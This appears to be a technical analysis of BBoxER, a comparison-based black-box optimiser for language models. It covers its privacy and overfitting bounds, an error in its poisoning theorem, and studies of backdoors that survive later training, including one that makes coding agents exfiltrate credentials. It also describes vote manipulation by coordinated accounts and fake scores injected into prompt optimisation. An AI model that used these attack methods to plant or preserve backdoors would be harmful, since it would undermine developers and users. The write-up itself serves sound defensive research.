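Labiad and colleagues put more weight on the loss changes, arguing that an attack's success depends on how well the attacker tunes it. BBoxER changes the loss less than the other methods in every comparison at similar accuracy, by factors of between 8 and about 860. But if training improves the model's predictions equally on training problems and unseen ones, the loss falls on both without revealing to an attacker which problems were in the training data. The factor of 860 also overstates BBoxER's advantage, because the DP-AdamW runs trained on all the text, including the example problems in the prompt, while ordinary fine-tuning used only the solutions.

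The experiment gives good evidence that BBoxER leaks less than ordinary fine-tuning of the whole model but, at least for this attack, little evidence that it leaks less than gradient training of only the normalisation layers.

### How the count limits overfitting

A model overfits when it does better on its training data than it would on new data of the same kind. For a single model chosen before the developer looks at the data, Hoeffding's inequality (1963) limits the chance that the accuracy on s independent examples differs from the true accuracy by ε or more. That chance is at most 2e^(−2sε²).

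BBoxER chooses its model after seeing the data, so it might pick one whose training score happens to be too high. But the seed determines all 2^b possible models in advance. The chance that at least one of them has a misleading score is no greater than the sum of their separate chances, which gives

P(gap ≥ ε) ≤ 2^b × 2e^(−2sε²).

Labiad and colleagues work through a case with s = 8,000, close to the size of GSM8K, and ε = 0.04, a gap of 4 percentage points. They accept a failure probability δ of 1/2. Solving for b gives

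b ≤ (ln δ + 2sε²) / ln 2 − 1 = (−0.69 + 25.6) / 0.69 − 1 ≈ 34.9,

so the developer can afford 34 rounds. The bound on the failure probability is 26% at 34 rounds and 52% at 35. Asking for a failure probability of 5% instead of 50% would cost only three rounds, since each round removed halves the bound.

Thirty-four rounds is far fewer than the 150 or more in Labiad's main experiments. The same formula gives a maximum gap of 8.1 points at 150 rounds and 11.4 points at 300. With these budgets, the largest average gain on GSM8K in the five-seed experiments was 3.6 points. The formula gives a worst-case limit, so the actual gap may be much smaller.

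The paper gets larger budgets from a different inequality, by Bennett and Bernstein, which is tighter when individual results vary little. Using this inequality requires an assumption about σ, the standard deviation of the result on a single example. When answers are either right or wrong, a model with accuracy p has σ = √(p(1 − p)), so an assumption about σ is also an assumption about accuracy. The table compares the paper's budgets with those the same formula gives for a model with 80% accuracy, roughly Qwen's starting accuracy.

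| Gap ε | σ assumed in the paper | Accuracy this implies | Budget in the paper | Budget at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.06 | 99.6% | 91 | 1 |
| 4 points | 0.3 | 90% | 88 | 51 |
| 6 points | 0.3 | 90% | 189 | 114 |
| 10 points | 0.3 | 90% | 482 | 300 |

Labiad and colleagues describe 100 to 150 rounds as the permissible budget for GSM8K. With that many rounds, the bound guarantees only that the gap is probably below 6 or 7 points for the models they tested, or a little more for the weaker ones. The bound improves with more data, because the permissible number of rounds grows in proportion to s. With 16,000 examples, the worked case would allow 71 rounds instead of 34.

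This guarantee still holds in a weaker form when some examples are poisoned. If an attacker alters m of the s examples, the training score of any given model changes by at most m/s, so the possible gap widens by at most that amount, or 1 percentage point with 1% poisoning. But the guarantee covers only average accuracy on ordinary problems, which a backdoor can leave unchanged.

### Where the argument comes from

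The counting argument is much older than language models. In *Self bounding learning algorithms* (2000), Freund proposed algorithms that output a reliable limit on their own error along with the model. Langford and Blum, in *Microchoice Bounds and Self Bounding Learning Algorithms*, developed a version for algorithms that make a series of choices from small sets. They picture the choices as a tree and divide the permitted failure probability δ equally at each branch, so that every possible final model gets a share. If C_i is the set of options at step i, the true error exceeds the training error by at most

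√((ln(1/δ) + Σ ln|C_i|) / 2s),

except with probability δ. With two options at every step, the sum is b ln 2, the same term as in the BBoxER bound. Langford and Blum count only the options that the algorithm actually met during its run, so the limit can be tighter when there happen to be few. Gat (2003), in *A Microchoice Bound for Continuous-Space Classification Algorithms*, took up the same structure for classifiers that start from an initial version and change it step by step.

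*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) applied the idea to analysts who test many hypotheses on the same data and use earlier results to choose each new one. If the answers so far fit into k bits, the analyst can have received at most 2^k different sets of answers, so the chance of a misleading result grows by at most a factor of 2^k. BBoxER works the same way, except that a program chooses the next hypothesis.

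The SparseValidate method uses the fact that a list of answers is easier to describe when most of them are the same. This could tighten the limits for OneFifth, where most candidates lose. If a developer stopped each run after 150 rounds or 30 wins, whichever came first, there would be only about 2^105 possible choice sequences instead of 2^150.

### What the count implies for poisoning

Suppose an attacker wants the final model to belong to some target set, such as all models with a particular backdoor. In the worst case, the attacker controls every vote. Even then, for a given seed, the attack can succeed only if at least one of the 2^b choice sequences leads to a model in the target set.

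Now imagine a run that ignores the data and settles each comparison by flipping a coin. Langford and Blum use this same distribution, with every choice made at random, to divide δ among the models. Each choice sequence comes up with probability 2^(−b), so if even one of them leads to the target, the coin-flip run has at least that chance of getting there. Averaging over seeds gives

P(the attacker can reach the target) ≤ 2^b × P(a coin-flip run reaches it).

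The attacker may know the seed when voting, but must have chosen the target without knowing it. Otherwise the attacker could pick a target from the models that the seed makes available.

The table shows how rare the target has to be before this limit becomes useful.

| Rounds | Factor 2^b | Coin-flip probability that keeps the attacker's chance to 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 34 | 1.7 × 10^10 | 6 × 10^(−13) |
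| 150 | 1.4 × 10^45 | 7 × 10^(−48) |
| 300 | 2.0 × 10^90 | 5 × 10^(−93) |

At 150 rounds, the limit protects only against extremely rare targets, such as a model that responds to a trigger by printing a 256-bit key that the attacker picked at random. Each model prints at most one key in response to a given trigger, so the 2^150 possible models cover at most 2^150 of the 2^256 keys. Even if the attacker controls every vote, the chance that their key is among those covered is at most 2^(−106), or about 10^(−32).

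Most attackers want something much less specific. If random changes made a model slightly more willing to answer harmful requests in one run out of a million, the formula would give a limit of 10^39, which is too high for counting to rule out the attack, though the attack might still fail. A developer also can't test whether a target has a coin-flip probability of 10^(−48) or 10^(−20), since neither would ever turn up.

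Using the average amount of information instead of the maximum gives a smaller figure but a weaker guarantee against rare events. If a fifth of OneFifth's candidates win, each outcome carries 0.72 bits on average, or 108 bits over 150 rounds. Dwork and colleagues show that when a bad event would have probability q if the model were independent of the data, k bits of average information can raise that probability to as much as k / (2 log₂(1/q)). With k = 108 and q = 2^(−300), this comes to 18%, whereas the hard limit of 2^150 models keeps it below 2^(−150). The average also holds only for honest data, because an attacker who controls the votes can make the outcomes as unusual as necessary.

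Dwork and colleagues therefore use a stricter measure called max-information. Max-information is at most k bits if seeing the output never makes any dataset more than 2^k times as probable as before. In the approximate version, this bound may fail with a small probability. For 150 two-way choices and a failure probability of one in a million, the approximate max-information is at most about 170 bits.

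### One example's influence

None of these measures limits how much a single example can change the model. For instance, a learner could choose between two models, A and B, according to the label of the first example in the dataset. Only one bit passes from the data to the model, so nobody can extract the dataset from it, and with only two possible models the learner can hardly overfit. But whoever writes the first example decides which model the learner chooses.

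Another learner lets 1,001 users vote between A and B, and it also passes on a single bit. But one user can change the result only if the other 1,000 votes split exactly 500 to 500. Even when the models are equally popular and everyone votes independently, that happens about 2.5% of the time. Both learners have the same branching factor and the same limits on extraction and overfitting, but the voting learner is much harder to poison.

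Dwork and colleagues make a similar point about differential privacy, which limits how much one person's data can affect the output. A short output may not be differentially private, because even a few bits may reveal too much about one person. A differentially private output can also be long, because a method can release a lot of information about a population while hiding each member of it.

BBoxER's protection against poisoning has to come from adding up many votes in each comparison. Suppose a developer saves compute by comparing each pair of candidates on one randomly chosen problem instead of all 7,473. Every comparison still returns one of two answers, so a run of 150 rounds still has at most 2^150 possible results, and all the limits on extraction and overfitting still hold. But an attacker who wrote the chosen problem could decide that round alone.

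## The poisoning theorem and its numbers

When thousands of votes decide a comparison, one false vote matters only if the honest votes are almost tied. Theorem 2 of the BBoxER paper uses this observation to bound the probability that poisoning changes the final model.

Suppose each of b rounds collects s votes between two models, the majority wins, and an attacker can alter up to m votes per round. According to Labiad and colleagues, the poisoned run ends with a different model from the honest run with probability at most

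b(2m + 1) / √(2πs).

All the randomness comes from the honest votes, which the theorem treats as independent draws. The attacker may have unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the system. The proof is short but contains a slip that makes the printed limit half what it should be.

### Only a near-tie can change

In a round with 1,001 votes, the candidate needs 501 to win. An attacker who can alter m = 10 votes can change the winner only if the honest total is between 491 and 510, a range of 20 totals, or 2m. Labiad and colleagues count 2m + 1 because they also include the exact tie possible with an even number of votes, and they leave open how the developer would break it. The extra total makes little difference unless m is very small.

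### How often near-ties happen

Let f₀ be the share of all users who would prefer the candidate. If the developer picks s users at random, the number who vote for the candidate has the same distribution as the number of heads in s tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability f₀. Near-ties are most likely when f₀ is 1/2, so an upper bound on their probability for a fair coin holds for every other value of f₀.

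With a fair coin, no total is more likely than the middle one, so the chance of landing on one of the 2m + 1 central totals is at most 2m + 1 times the chance of the middle total. Labiad and colleagues take the chance of the middle total to be at most 1/√(2πs), which gives a bound of (2m + 1)/√(2πs) for one round.

This value is too small, as four coin tosses show. They can fall in 16 ways, six of which have exactly two heads, so the chance of two heads is 6/16, or 0.375. The formula gives 0.199. For 100 tosses, dividing the number of ways to get 50 heads by 2^100 gives 0.0796, while the formula gives 0.0399.

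The correct value comes from the bell curve that approximates the coin tosses. A bell curve with standard deviation σ has a height of 1/(σ√(2π)) at its centre, and the number of heads in s fair tosses has a standard deviation of √s/2. The height is therefore

2/√(2πs) = √(2/(πs)),

which is twice the printed value. The printed value would be right if the standard deviation were √s. For 100 tosses, the corrected formula gives 0.0798, just above the true figure. It never falls below the true figure, so it can safely serve as a limit.

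The slip makes the printed result false, at least for a single round. With 100 votes, two equally good models and m = 1, the printed limit is 0.120. The honest total is 49, 50 or 51 with probability 0.236. Even if we count only the two totals from which one vote changes the winner, the chance is 0.158. Doubling the limit repairs the theorem:

P(the final model changes) ≤ b(2m + 1) × √(2/(πs)).

### Adding up the rounds

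The honest run and the poisoned run start with the same candidate, because the seed determines it. They keep proposing the same candidates as long as their outcomes agree, and the outcomes can first differ only in a round where the honest votes are nearly tied. The chance that at least one of b rounds is a near-tie is at most b times the chance for one round. Under the theorem, a run counts as changed once any outcome changes, so later rounds don't matter.

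Labiad and colleagues assume that the attacker alters the votes in each round independently, but the proof doesn't need this assumption. If no honest round is close, no attack works, however well the attacker coordinates the false votes.

By the same reasoning, an attacker may not need m false votes in every round. An attacker who can see the honest votes before acting could wait for a near-tie and alter votes only then. Ten false votes in the whole run would then be as effective at changing the final model as 10 in each of 150 rounds.

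### What the limit comes to

The table gives the limit for 150 rounds, the budget in many of Labiad's experiments.

| Votes per round | Corrupted votes per round | Printed limit | Corrected limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7,473 (GSM8K) | 1 | 2.08 | 4.15 |
| 1 million | 1 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 1 million | 10 | 1.26 | 2.51 |
| 1 billion | 10 | 0.040 | 0.079 |
| 1 billion | 100 | 0.38 | 0.76 |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 3.79 | 7.57 |

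Limits of 2.08 and 4.15 are uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. For a dataset the size of GSM8K, the theorem therefore provides no guarantee against even one corrupted vote per round.

A tighter proof wouldn't help much. If the votes are fresh in each round and every candidate is exactly as good as the current model, one well-placed vote can change the outcome of a given round with probability 1.8%, and that of at least one of 150 rounds with probability 94%.

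The developer needs about 52 million votes per round, or 7.7 billion over the run, to bring the corrected limit down to 5% against one corrupted vote per round. Only a company with an enormous number of users could collect that many, but Labiad and colleagues do suggest learning from the combined feedback of billions of users.

The next table shows how many corrupted votes per round the theorem allows if the developer accepts a 5% chance of a changed model after 150 rounds.

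| Votes per round | Corrupted votes tolerated | As a share of the votes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 1 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1 billion | 6 | 1 in 167 million |
| 10 billion | 20 | 1 in 500 million |
| 1 trillion | 208 | 1 in 4.8 billion |

The tolerable number grows roughly with the square root of s, so multiplying the number of votes by a hundred raises it about tenfold and lowers the tolerable share.

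The number of rounds matters just as much. Labiad and colleagues write in one place that poisoning is unlikely to succeed unless m is of order √s, which leaves out the rounds. Elsewhere they give the threshold as √s/b. With a billion votes (s) and 150 rounds (b), √s is about 32,000 and √s/b is about 210. Even at 210 corrupted votes (m), the corrected limit is 1.6, so m has to be well below √s/b before the theorem gives any protection.

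This conflicts with the guarantee against overfitting, which allows the number of rounds to grow in proportion to s. A developer who ran four times as many rounds on four times as many votes would double the limit on poisoning.

### Fixed shares and fixed counts

An attacker who holds a fixed share of the votes gains influence as the number of votes, s, grows. The number of corrupted votes grows in proportion to s, while the standard deviation of the honest total is only about √s/2. With 7,473 votes, the standard deviation is 43 and 1% of the votes is about 74, so an attacker with 1% can change the winner of a round between equally good models 91% of the time. With a billion votes, the standard deviation is about 15,800 and 1% is 10 million, so the attacker can decide every such round.

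Labiad and colleagues cite attacks that corrupt 1 to 5% of the data as a reason to want a more robust method, but their theorem doesn't apply at rates near those. Even the 0.5% at which Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model would amount to 37 problems in GSM8K, where the theorem can't cover even one. The rates aren't strictly comparable, because those attackers wanted a particular behaviour and the theorem counts any change to the model. Still, the theorem gives no guarantee against the published attacks.

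A comparison-based method has a clearer theoretical advantage over gradient training when the number of poisoned examples is fixed. The evidence on gradient training comes from Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 poisoned documents planted a backdoor regardless of the amount of clean text. They pretrained 72 models, varying model size, the number of poisoned documents and the random seed. For the two smallest sizes, they also halved and doubled the amount of text. Models of different sizes picked up the backdoor at a similar stage of training, most consistently with 500 poisoned documents.

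They then tested whether the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data by teaching a half-trained Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poisoned share ranged from 0.1% to 5%, yet the backdoor's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen so far. Further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

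Under Theorem 2, twenty times as many votes would raise the tolerable m by a factor of about 4.5. BBoxER's guarantee therefore improves with scale, whereas the robustness of ordinary gradient training apparently doesn't.

However, it starts from a very low level. If 250 votes were corrupted in every round, the developer would need 1.4 trillion votes per round to keep the corrected limit at 5% over 150 rounds. The two thresholds also measure different things, since 250 documents planted a working backdoor, whereas 250 corrupted votes might only replace one harmless candidate with another.

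### When the winner is clear

The theorem assumes the worst about every contest, namely that the two models are equally good. If users clearly prefer one of them, the protection is far stronger. Let γ be the distance between the true preference and 1/2, so that γ = 0.05 means a 55 to 45 split. To change the winner, chance has to close whatever gap the attacker's votes leave. Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability of this in one round to

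exp(−2s(γ − m/s)²),

provided the corrupted share m/s is smaller than γ. The table uses s = 7,473 and γ = 0.05.

| Corrupted share | Limit for one round | Limit for 150 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 × 10^(−11) | 6 × 10^(−9) |
| 2% | 1.4 × 10^(−6) | 0.0002 |
| 3% | 0.0025 | 0.38 |
| 4% | 0.22 | No limit |
| 5% | No limit | No limit |

So if every contest is this clear, a dataset the size of GSM8K can withstand about 150 corrupted votes per round, whereas in the worst case it couldn't guarantee anything against one. More votes now also help against a fixed corrupted share, because the limit falls exponentially with s as long as that share stays below γ. The tolerable m grows in proportion to s, which is the fastest growth possible for any defence if the Lethal Dose Conjecture holds.

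I would not expect margins like this in most rounds, but this can be put in terms of the published gains.

A 55 to 45 split of 7,473 votes is a lead of 747. Qwen's total gain over 300 rounds was about 3.6 percentage points, which would be roughly 270 of the training problems, so a single winning candidate is very unlikely to have led by 747. Losing candidates may lose by more, but the one-fifth rule shrinks the steps after every loss, which keeps later candidates close to the current model and the votes close to a tie.

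Real runs probably fall between the two extremes. Suppose the true preference is equally likely to be anywhere from 45 to 55%. With 7,473 fresh votes per round, one corrupted vote per round would have a 0.27% chance of being able to change a given round's outcome, and a 33% chance of being able to change at least one outcome in 150 rounds. With a billion votes per round, ten of them corrupted, the chance over the whole run is about 0.003%, compared with the worst-case limit of 7.9%. However, an attacker with 1% of the votes could change about a fifth of the rounds regardless of s, and would almost certainly change at least one.

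### Problems on which both models agree

Theorem 2 assumes that every vote favours one model or the other, but on GSM8K only the problems on which the two models differ affect the result.

If two models differ on 5% of GSM8K's training problems, the round depends on those 374 problems. When each is equally likely to favour either model, the gap between the two scores has a standard deviation of √374, or about 19 problems.

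One corrupted label can change the gap between the current model's score and the candidate's by 2 points. The attacker picks a problem that the current model gets right and the candidate gets wrong, then replaces the stored answer with the candidate's wrong one, so the current model loses a point and the candidate gains one. Ten such labels move the gap by 20 points, enough to change the winner in about 70% of rounds between equally good models. The printed theorem would limit the probability of changing the winner in one round to 9.7%, and the corrected theorem would limit it to 19%.

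Reaching 70% requires choosing the labels carefully. A false answer to a problem that both models get right usually makes both wrong, which leaves the gap unchanged. Ten labels chosen at random would include only 0.5 disputed problems on average. The attacker in the threat model knows the starting model and the clean data, so they could look for problems that the model only sometimes solves, where small changes to the parameters are most likely to matter.

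The developer could restore the theorem's assumption by tossing a coin for every problem on which the models agree. The noise from these 7,099 coin tosses would hide most small manipulations, but also most real improvements, because a candidate that was truly 21 problems better would win only about 60% of the time.

### The same problems in every round

The theorem also requires fresh votes in each round. Votes from new users don't depend on how the optimiser arrived at the candidate. Labiad's experiments instead score every candidate on the same 7,473 problems. By round 50, the candidate depends on 49 earlier results from those problems, so the votes are no longer independent of the models they compare.

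To see why random sampling matters, suppose the same 1,000 users vote in every round, and 500 always prefer cautious models while 500 always prefer bold ones. Any contest between a cautious model and a bold one ends in an exact tie, so a single false vote decides it. If the developer instead drew 1,000 new users from the same population each time, each model's vote count would have a standard deviation of about 16, and an exact tie would occur only 2.5% of the time.

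A valid limit for reused data has to cover every comparison the run could have reached, not just the b comparisons it made. If each comparison has two possible outcomes, the run could have reached up to 2^b − 1 comparisons. In the worst case, the limit for GSM8K with m = 1 then exceeds 100% after six rounds. If every possible comparison had a 55 to 45 split and the attacker corrupted 1% of the data, the limit would be 4.4% after 30 rounds but would pass 100% by round 35.

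Another option is to split the dataset into 150 parts and use each part once. Each round then has fresh votes, and a corrupted problem can influence only one round. With about 50 problems per round and a clear vote on each, one corrupted problem could change the result at most 22% of the time, compared with 94% if its vote counted in all 150 rounds. But two models that differ on 5% of problems would disagree on only two or three of the 50, so the optimiser would learn very little.

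### Choosing among many candidates

The proof doesn't cover D-CMA, which selects the best part of a population instead of holding two-way votes. Suppose it keeps the best 20 of 41 candidates, and their scores on GSM8K have a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, or 75 problems. The scores of the candidates ranked 20th and 21st would then typically differ by about 5 problems. One corrupted label can change the difference between two candidates by 2, so corrupting three well-chosen labels would often swap them.

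If D-CMA also weights the selected candidates by rank, swapping any two adjacent ones changes the next population. Among the top 21 candidates, at least one adjacent pair will almost certainly have scores within two problems of each other. A run of 150 candidates has three populations, so there are fewer decisions to attack than with OneFifth, but each is much easier to change.

### Checking the margins after a run

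The first step of the proof, which shows that only a near-tie can change, needs no assumption about randomness. A developer who uses OneFifth can therefore apply this step to a finished run, even one that reused its data.

The developer records the gap between the two scores in every round. If m corrupted problems could not have changed the winner in any round, the honest data would have produced the same outcome in round 1, hence the same candidate in round 2, and so on to the same final model. This holds even if the recorded scores include the corrupted problems.

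In the invented four-round example, the candidates won by 21, lost by 47, lost by 2 and won by 9. One corrupted problem could turn the loss by 2 into a tie, which would still leave the current model in place, but two could turn it into a win. The developer would therefore know that one corrupted problem had not affected the final model, but could not rule out that two had.

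## What poisoning can still do to a black-box-optimised model

Theorem 2 deals with an attacker who alters a few votes during a BBoxER run. An attacker might still succeed if the starting model already contains a backdoor, if one person controls thousands of accounts, or if the metric leaves out the behaviour the attacker wants to change.

### A backdoor in the starting model

BBoxER runs after all other training, so it starts with whatever the earlier stages put into the model. If poisoned preference data has already planted a backdoor, every candidate is a slightly altered copy of a backdoored model, and the training problems don't contain the trigger. If a candidate happened to lose the backdoor without getting better at mathematics, its score would stay the same, so the optimiser would not favour it.

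The changes are also small. In the membership-inference test by Labiad and colleagues, BBoxER changed the model's loss on the training solutions far less than ordinary fine-tuning did. A method that barely changes predictions on its own training data probably also leaves most backdoors in place.

Labiad and colleagues do claim protection against one kind of corrupted starting model. They cite Feng and Tramèr, who showed that an attacker can build a pretrained model that stores the gradient from a single training input, and then recover private data after fine-tuning. BBoxER computes no gradients, so this attack should fail. But it targets privacy, and a backdoor that changes the model's behaviour doesn't need gradients to survive.

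The best evidence on whether backdoors survive further training comes from gradient training. In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in three Qwen models that write and run code. When a model read a particular comment in a file, it ran a command that sent stored credentials to the attacker. They then trained each model as an unsuspecting developer might, with 3,000 updates of supervised fine-tuning on clean examples and 150 steps of GRPO. The table shows the percentage of 100 triggered test cases in which each model ran the command.

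| Model size | Before clean training | After fine-tuning | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100 | 8 | 7 |
| 7 billion | 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 30 billion | 100 | 7 | 8 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but GRPO removed almost none of what remained. When the trigger appeared at the first possible point in the task, the rate at which the largest model ran the command rose from 6% to 12% during GRPO, though with 100 cases the increase could be due to chance. None of the models ran the command in the 100 test cases without a trigger.

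An attacker can also prepare a backdoor to withstand later training. Zhan and colleagues strengthened a backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model before handing the model over, and the backdoor still worked in 74% of cases after fine-tuning and 76% after GRPO. The strengthened and ordinary versions both solved 9% of the tasks in a standard software-engineering benchmark, so a user would not have been able to tell them apart by their scores.

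GRPO is probably a better guide to BBoxER than fine-tuning is, because GRPO and BBoxER both try to raise a score on the task, whereas fine-tuning imitates complete examples. Zhan and colleagues cite two earlier studies with similar results. *Sleeper Agents* (2024) found that backdoors making models insert vulnerable code survived PPO safety training, and *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found that GRPO improved the model's task performance but left the backdoor essentially unchanged.

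By contrast, Sanderson and colleagues found that PPO with a clean reward model nearly eliminated their backdoor. But their reward model penalised harmful answers, whereas Zhan's reward measured only progress on software tasks. Reinforcement learning can probably remove a backdoor only if the planted behaviour appears during training and the reward penalises it, and BBoxER runs on GSM8K meet neither condition.

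A developer who suspects that the starting model is poisoned should therefore try to remove the poisoning before running BBoxER. *A Study of Backdoors in Instruction Fine-tuned Language Models* (Raghuram, Kesidis and Miller, 2024) proposes defences that include fine-tuning the model on a small clean dataset. Zhan's results suggest that this helps considerably but can't be relied on to remove the poisoning completely.

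### Coordinated accounts

If users supply the votes, an attacker's influence depends on how many accounts the attacker controls. Suppose a chatbot has 100 million users, one attacker runs 10,000 accounts, and the developer asks a million randomly chosen users to vote between two models in each round. About 100 of those voters will be the attacker's accounts. If the models are equally popular, the gap between their vote counts from other users has a standard deviation of about 1,000. The attacker decides the round whenever that gap is below 100, which happens about 8% of the time, or in 12 of 150 rounds.

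Asking all 100 million users would make this worse. All 10,000 of the attacker's accounts would vote, while the standard deviation of the gap would rise only to 10,000, so the attacker would decide 68% of the evenly matched rounds. Collecting more votes helps against a fixed number of accounts only if the extra votes come from new honest users, because polling a larger share of the same users also brings in more of the attacker's accounts.

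An attacker who can decide a round has only limited control, because the optimiser draws the candidates at random. The coin-flip attack by Hillel and colleagues wouldn't work here, since voters choose between two complete models and the optimiser never trains on the models' answers. But an attacker who knows the seed and the past outcomes can build each candidate privately, test it for the behaviour they want, and vote accordingly.

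For example, suppose a candidate typically raises or lowers the model's compliance with harmful requests by 0.1 percentage points, and that these changes add up. If an attacker who decided all 150 rounds accepted every candidate that raised compliance, about half of them, the one-fifth rule would double the step size about every three rounds until the changes ruined the model. Accepting only the fifth that raised compliance most would keep the step size steady. Those 30 candidates would add about 0.14 points each, or 4.2 points in total. In an honest run, 30 accepted candidates would typically move compliance by about half a point in either direction.

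This kind of selection amplifies tendencies that small random changes already affect. A backdoor with a precise trigger would be much harder to build this way, because almost no candidate would move the model towards one.

### A limit that holds at a fixed rate

A simpler argument than Theorem 2 gives a useful guarantee against an attacker who controls a fixed share of the data, which Theorem 2 does not. The argument assumes that the developer scores every model on the same s examples, that the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1, and that the final model does at least as well on the poisoned data as the starting model.

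Let C be a model's average loss on the clean data and P its average loss on the poisoned data. If the attacker alters m examples, C and P differ by at most m/s for any model. Therefore

C(final) ≤ P(final) + m/s ≤ P(start) + m/s ≤ C(start) + 2m/s.

With 1% poison, the model's accuracy on the clean training data can fall by at most 2 percentage points. This bound holds for any number of rounds and any attacker, even if the votes aren't independent.

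The worst case is unlikely. On GSM8K, 1% is about 74 problems. The starting model would have to answer all 74 correctly, and the final model would have to give the attacker's wrong answer to every one. The final model would then gain 74 points on the poisoned data, so it could fail 74 other problems that the starting model solved and still get the same score, despite solving 148 fewer problems correctly.

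If the model's score on the poisoned data rises, the guarantee on its clean accuracy improves by the same amount. Qwen gained about 3.6 points on the test problems after 300 rounds. If its training score rose equally, then even with 1% poison its accuracy on the clean training data must have risen by at least 1.6 points. Llama-Instruct gained only 1.3 points on the test problems, so under the same assumption its clean accuracy could have fallen by up to 0.7 points.

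OneFifth meets the third condition automatically, because it keeps the current model unless a candidate beats it. With D-CMA, the best candidate could in principle be worse than the starting model, so the developer should include the starting model in the final choice.

The argument fails if each round uses new voters, as Theorem 2 requires. A candidate that would have lost by up to 2m votes under honest voting could then win, and such losses could accumulate over many rounds. The developer could restore the limit by comparing the finished model with the starting one on a single fixed dataset.

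Gradient training can have the same guarantee. A developer could run DPO or RLHF, compare the new model with the starting model on a bounded score such as accuracy, and discard the new model if it scored worse. The 2m/s limit therefore gives BBoxER no advantage over gradient training, but it is a reason to make this check with any training method.

### Behaviour the metric misses

Many of the published backdoors would pass this check. For instance, Rando and Tramèr's poisoned reward models ranked ordinary pairs about as accurately as the clean model did. The 2m/s limit applies to the average score on the training examples, but a backdoor appears on inputs that are rare or absent there, so a model could gain 3 points on GSM8K and still leak passwords whenever a trigger appeared.

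Even without an attacker, training on one metric can worsen results on another. In one run, Labiad and colleagues adjusted the output layer of the Llama base model. Accuracy rose by 2.19 points on GSM8K but fell by 2.20 points on SVAMP, which has simpler problems. None of the benchmarks they report tests whether the model refuses harmful requests.

The choice of metric can matter as much as the poison. In *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) studied prompt optimisation, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a chatbot's standing instructions after reading users' queries and the scores of the chatbot's responses. No weights change. The researchers used GPT-4.1 as both the optimiser and the chatbot, and ran 50 rounds of ten queries each. In most runs, every query came from a set of harmful requests. They measured how often the chatbot complied with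 300 other harmful requests. The table gives this rate before optimisation and its highest value during optimisation.

| Experiment | Before | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries, scored for helpfulness | 7% | 5% |
| Harmful queries, scored for correctness | 8% | 27% |
| Helpfulness score replaced by a harmfulness score | 7% | 54% |
| Fake scores written into the queries | 7% | 30% |
| Fake scores, with correctness as the real metric | 8% | 56% |
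| Fake scores, with only 10% of queries from the harmful set | 8% | 18% |
| Fake scores, with the queries clearly marked off | 7% | 15% |

The first two experiments used untampered scores and the same kind of queries, and differed only in the metric. The helpfulness score apparently also rewarded safety, because the optimiser added safety instructions after the first batch. The correctness score didn't have this effect, and the chatbot became more harmful.

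In the third experiment, the attacker controlled the metric. A comparison-based optimiser would be just as vulnerable, because a corrupted scoring program affects every vote in every round. The same problem arises if a developer uses a reward model to compare candidates. An attacker who had poisoned 0.5% of the reward model's preference data could influence its scores for every response with the targeted feature, so the share of corrupted votes could be far higher than 0.5%. The poisoning theorem requires independent votes, and votes are not independent when one reward model scores thousands of responses.

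The fake scores worked because the optimiser read the queries and treated part of their text as feedback. BBoxER's optimiser never reads the queries, so this attack could affect it only by changing the verdicts of a language model acting as the judge. Some of the rise with 10% harmful queries may also have a cause other than the fake scores, because Zhao and colleagues compare that result with the first experiment and report no run with the same mixture of queries and no fake scores.

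Qiu and colleagues claim that evolution strategies are less prone than reinforcement learning to reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in its reward. That might reduce the damage from a badly chosen metric, but it wouldn't help much if an attacker had changed the metric to reward harm.

### A test with malicious voters

The closest published test of the voting idea seems to be *FeedSign* (Cai, Chen and Zhu, 2025). FeedSign trains a model on data held by several parties, called clients. At each step, all the clients generate the same random change to the model, and each sends a one-bit vote on whether that change reduces the loss on its own data. The model then takes a fixed-size step in the direction of the change if the majority votes yes, and in the opposite direction if it votes no. FeedSign therefore moves the model at every step, whereas OneFifth leaves it unchanged when a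 candidate loses.

Cai and colleagues used FeedSign to train a 125-million-parameter language model with five clients, one of which always reversed its vote. They compared it with a method that averages the clients' numerical estimates, where the malicious client sent random numbers instead. FeedSign scored higher on 10 of 11 tasks, including a sentiment test (83.2% to 79.0%) and a reading test (42.8 to 35.8). On the sentiment test, it also matched a single-party version trained without an attacker, which scored 82.6%. When 25 clients trained an image classifier, FeedSign tolerated one or two malicious clients but did noticeably worse with three.

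A malicious client can slow training by reversing its vote. If each honest client picks the better direction 70% of the time, the majority vote of five honest clients is right 84% of the time. If one of the five always votes for the worse direction, the majority is right 65% of the time. In the convergence analysis by Cai and colleagues, progress depends on how far the chance of a correct step is above one half. In this example that margin falls from 34 to 15 percentage points, so a single malicious client would slow training by more than half.

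These results support the idea that majority votes limit the damage from a few hostile participants, who made up a fifth of the voters in the language-model test. But the attackers only tried to stop the model from learning, and Cai and colleagues argue that always reversing the vote is the most effective way to do that. Cai and colleagues did not test an attacker who wants to plant a behaviour and votes for whichever direction strengthens it.

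### The missing experiment

Labiad and colleagues analyse poisoning only in theory, with no poisoning experiment in their paper or its appendices. There also appears to be no published test of whether any other comparison-based method protects a language model from backdoors during post-training.

A fair test would train a model with each method on the same poisoned data and stop each run at the same gain in accuracy. Otherwise, a method could look robust only because its model had learned almost nothing from any of the data, including the poison. Labiad's membership-inference test already compares methods at similar accuracy and could serve as a template.

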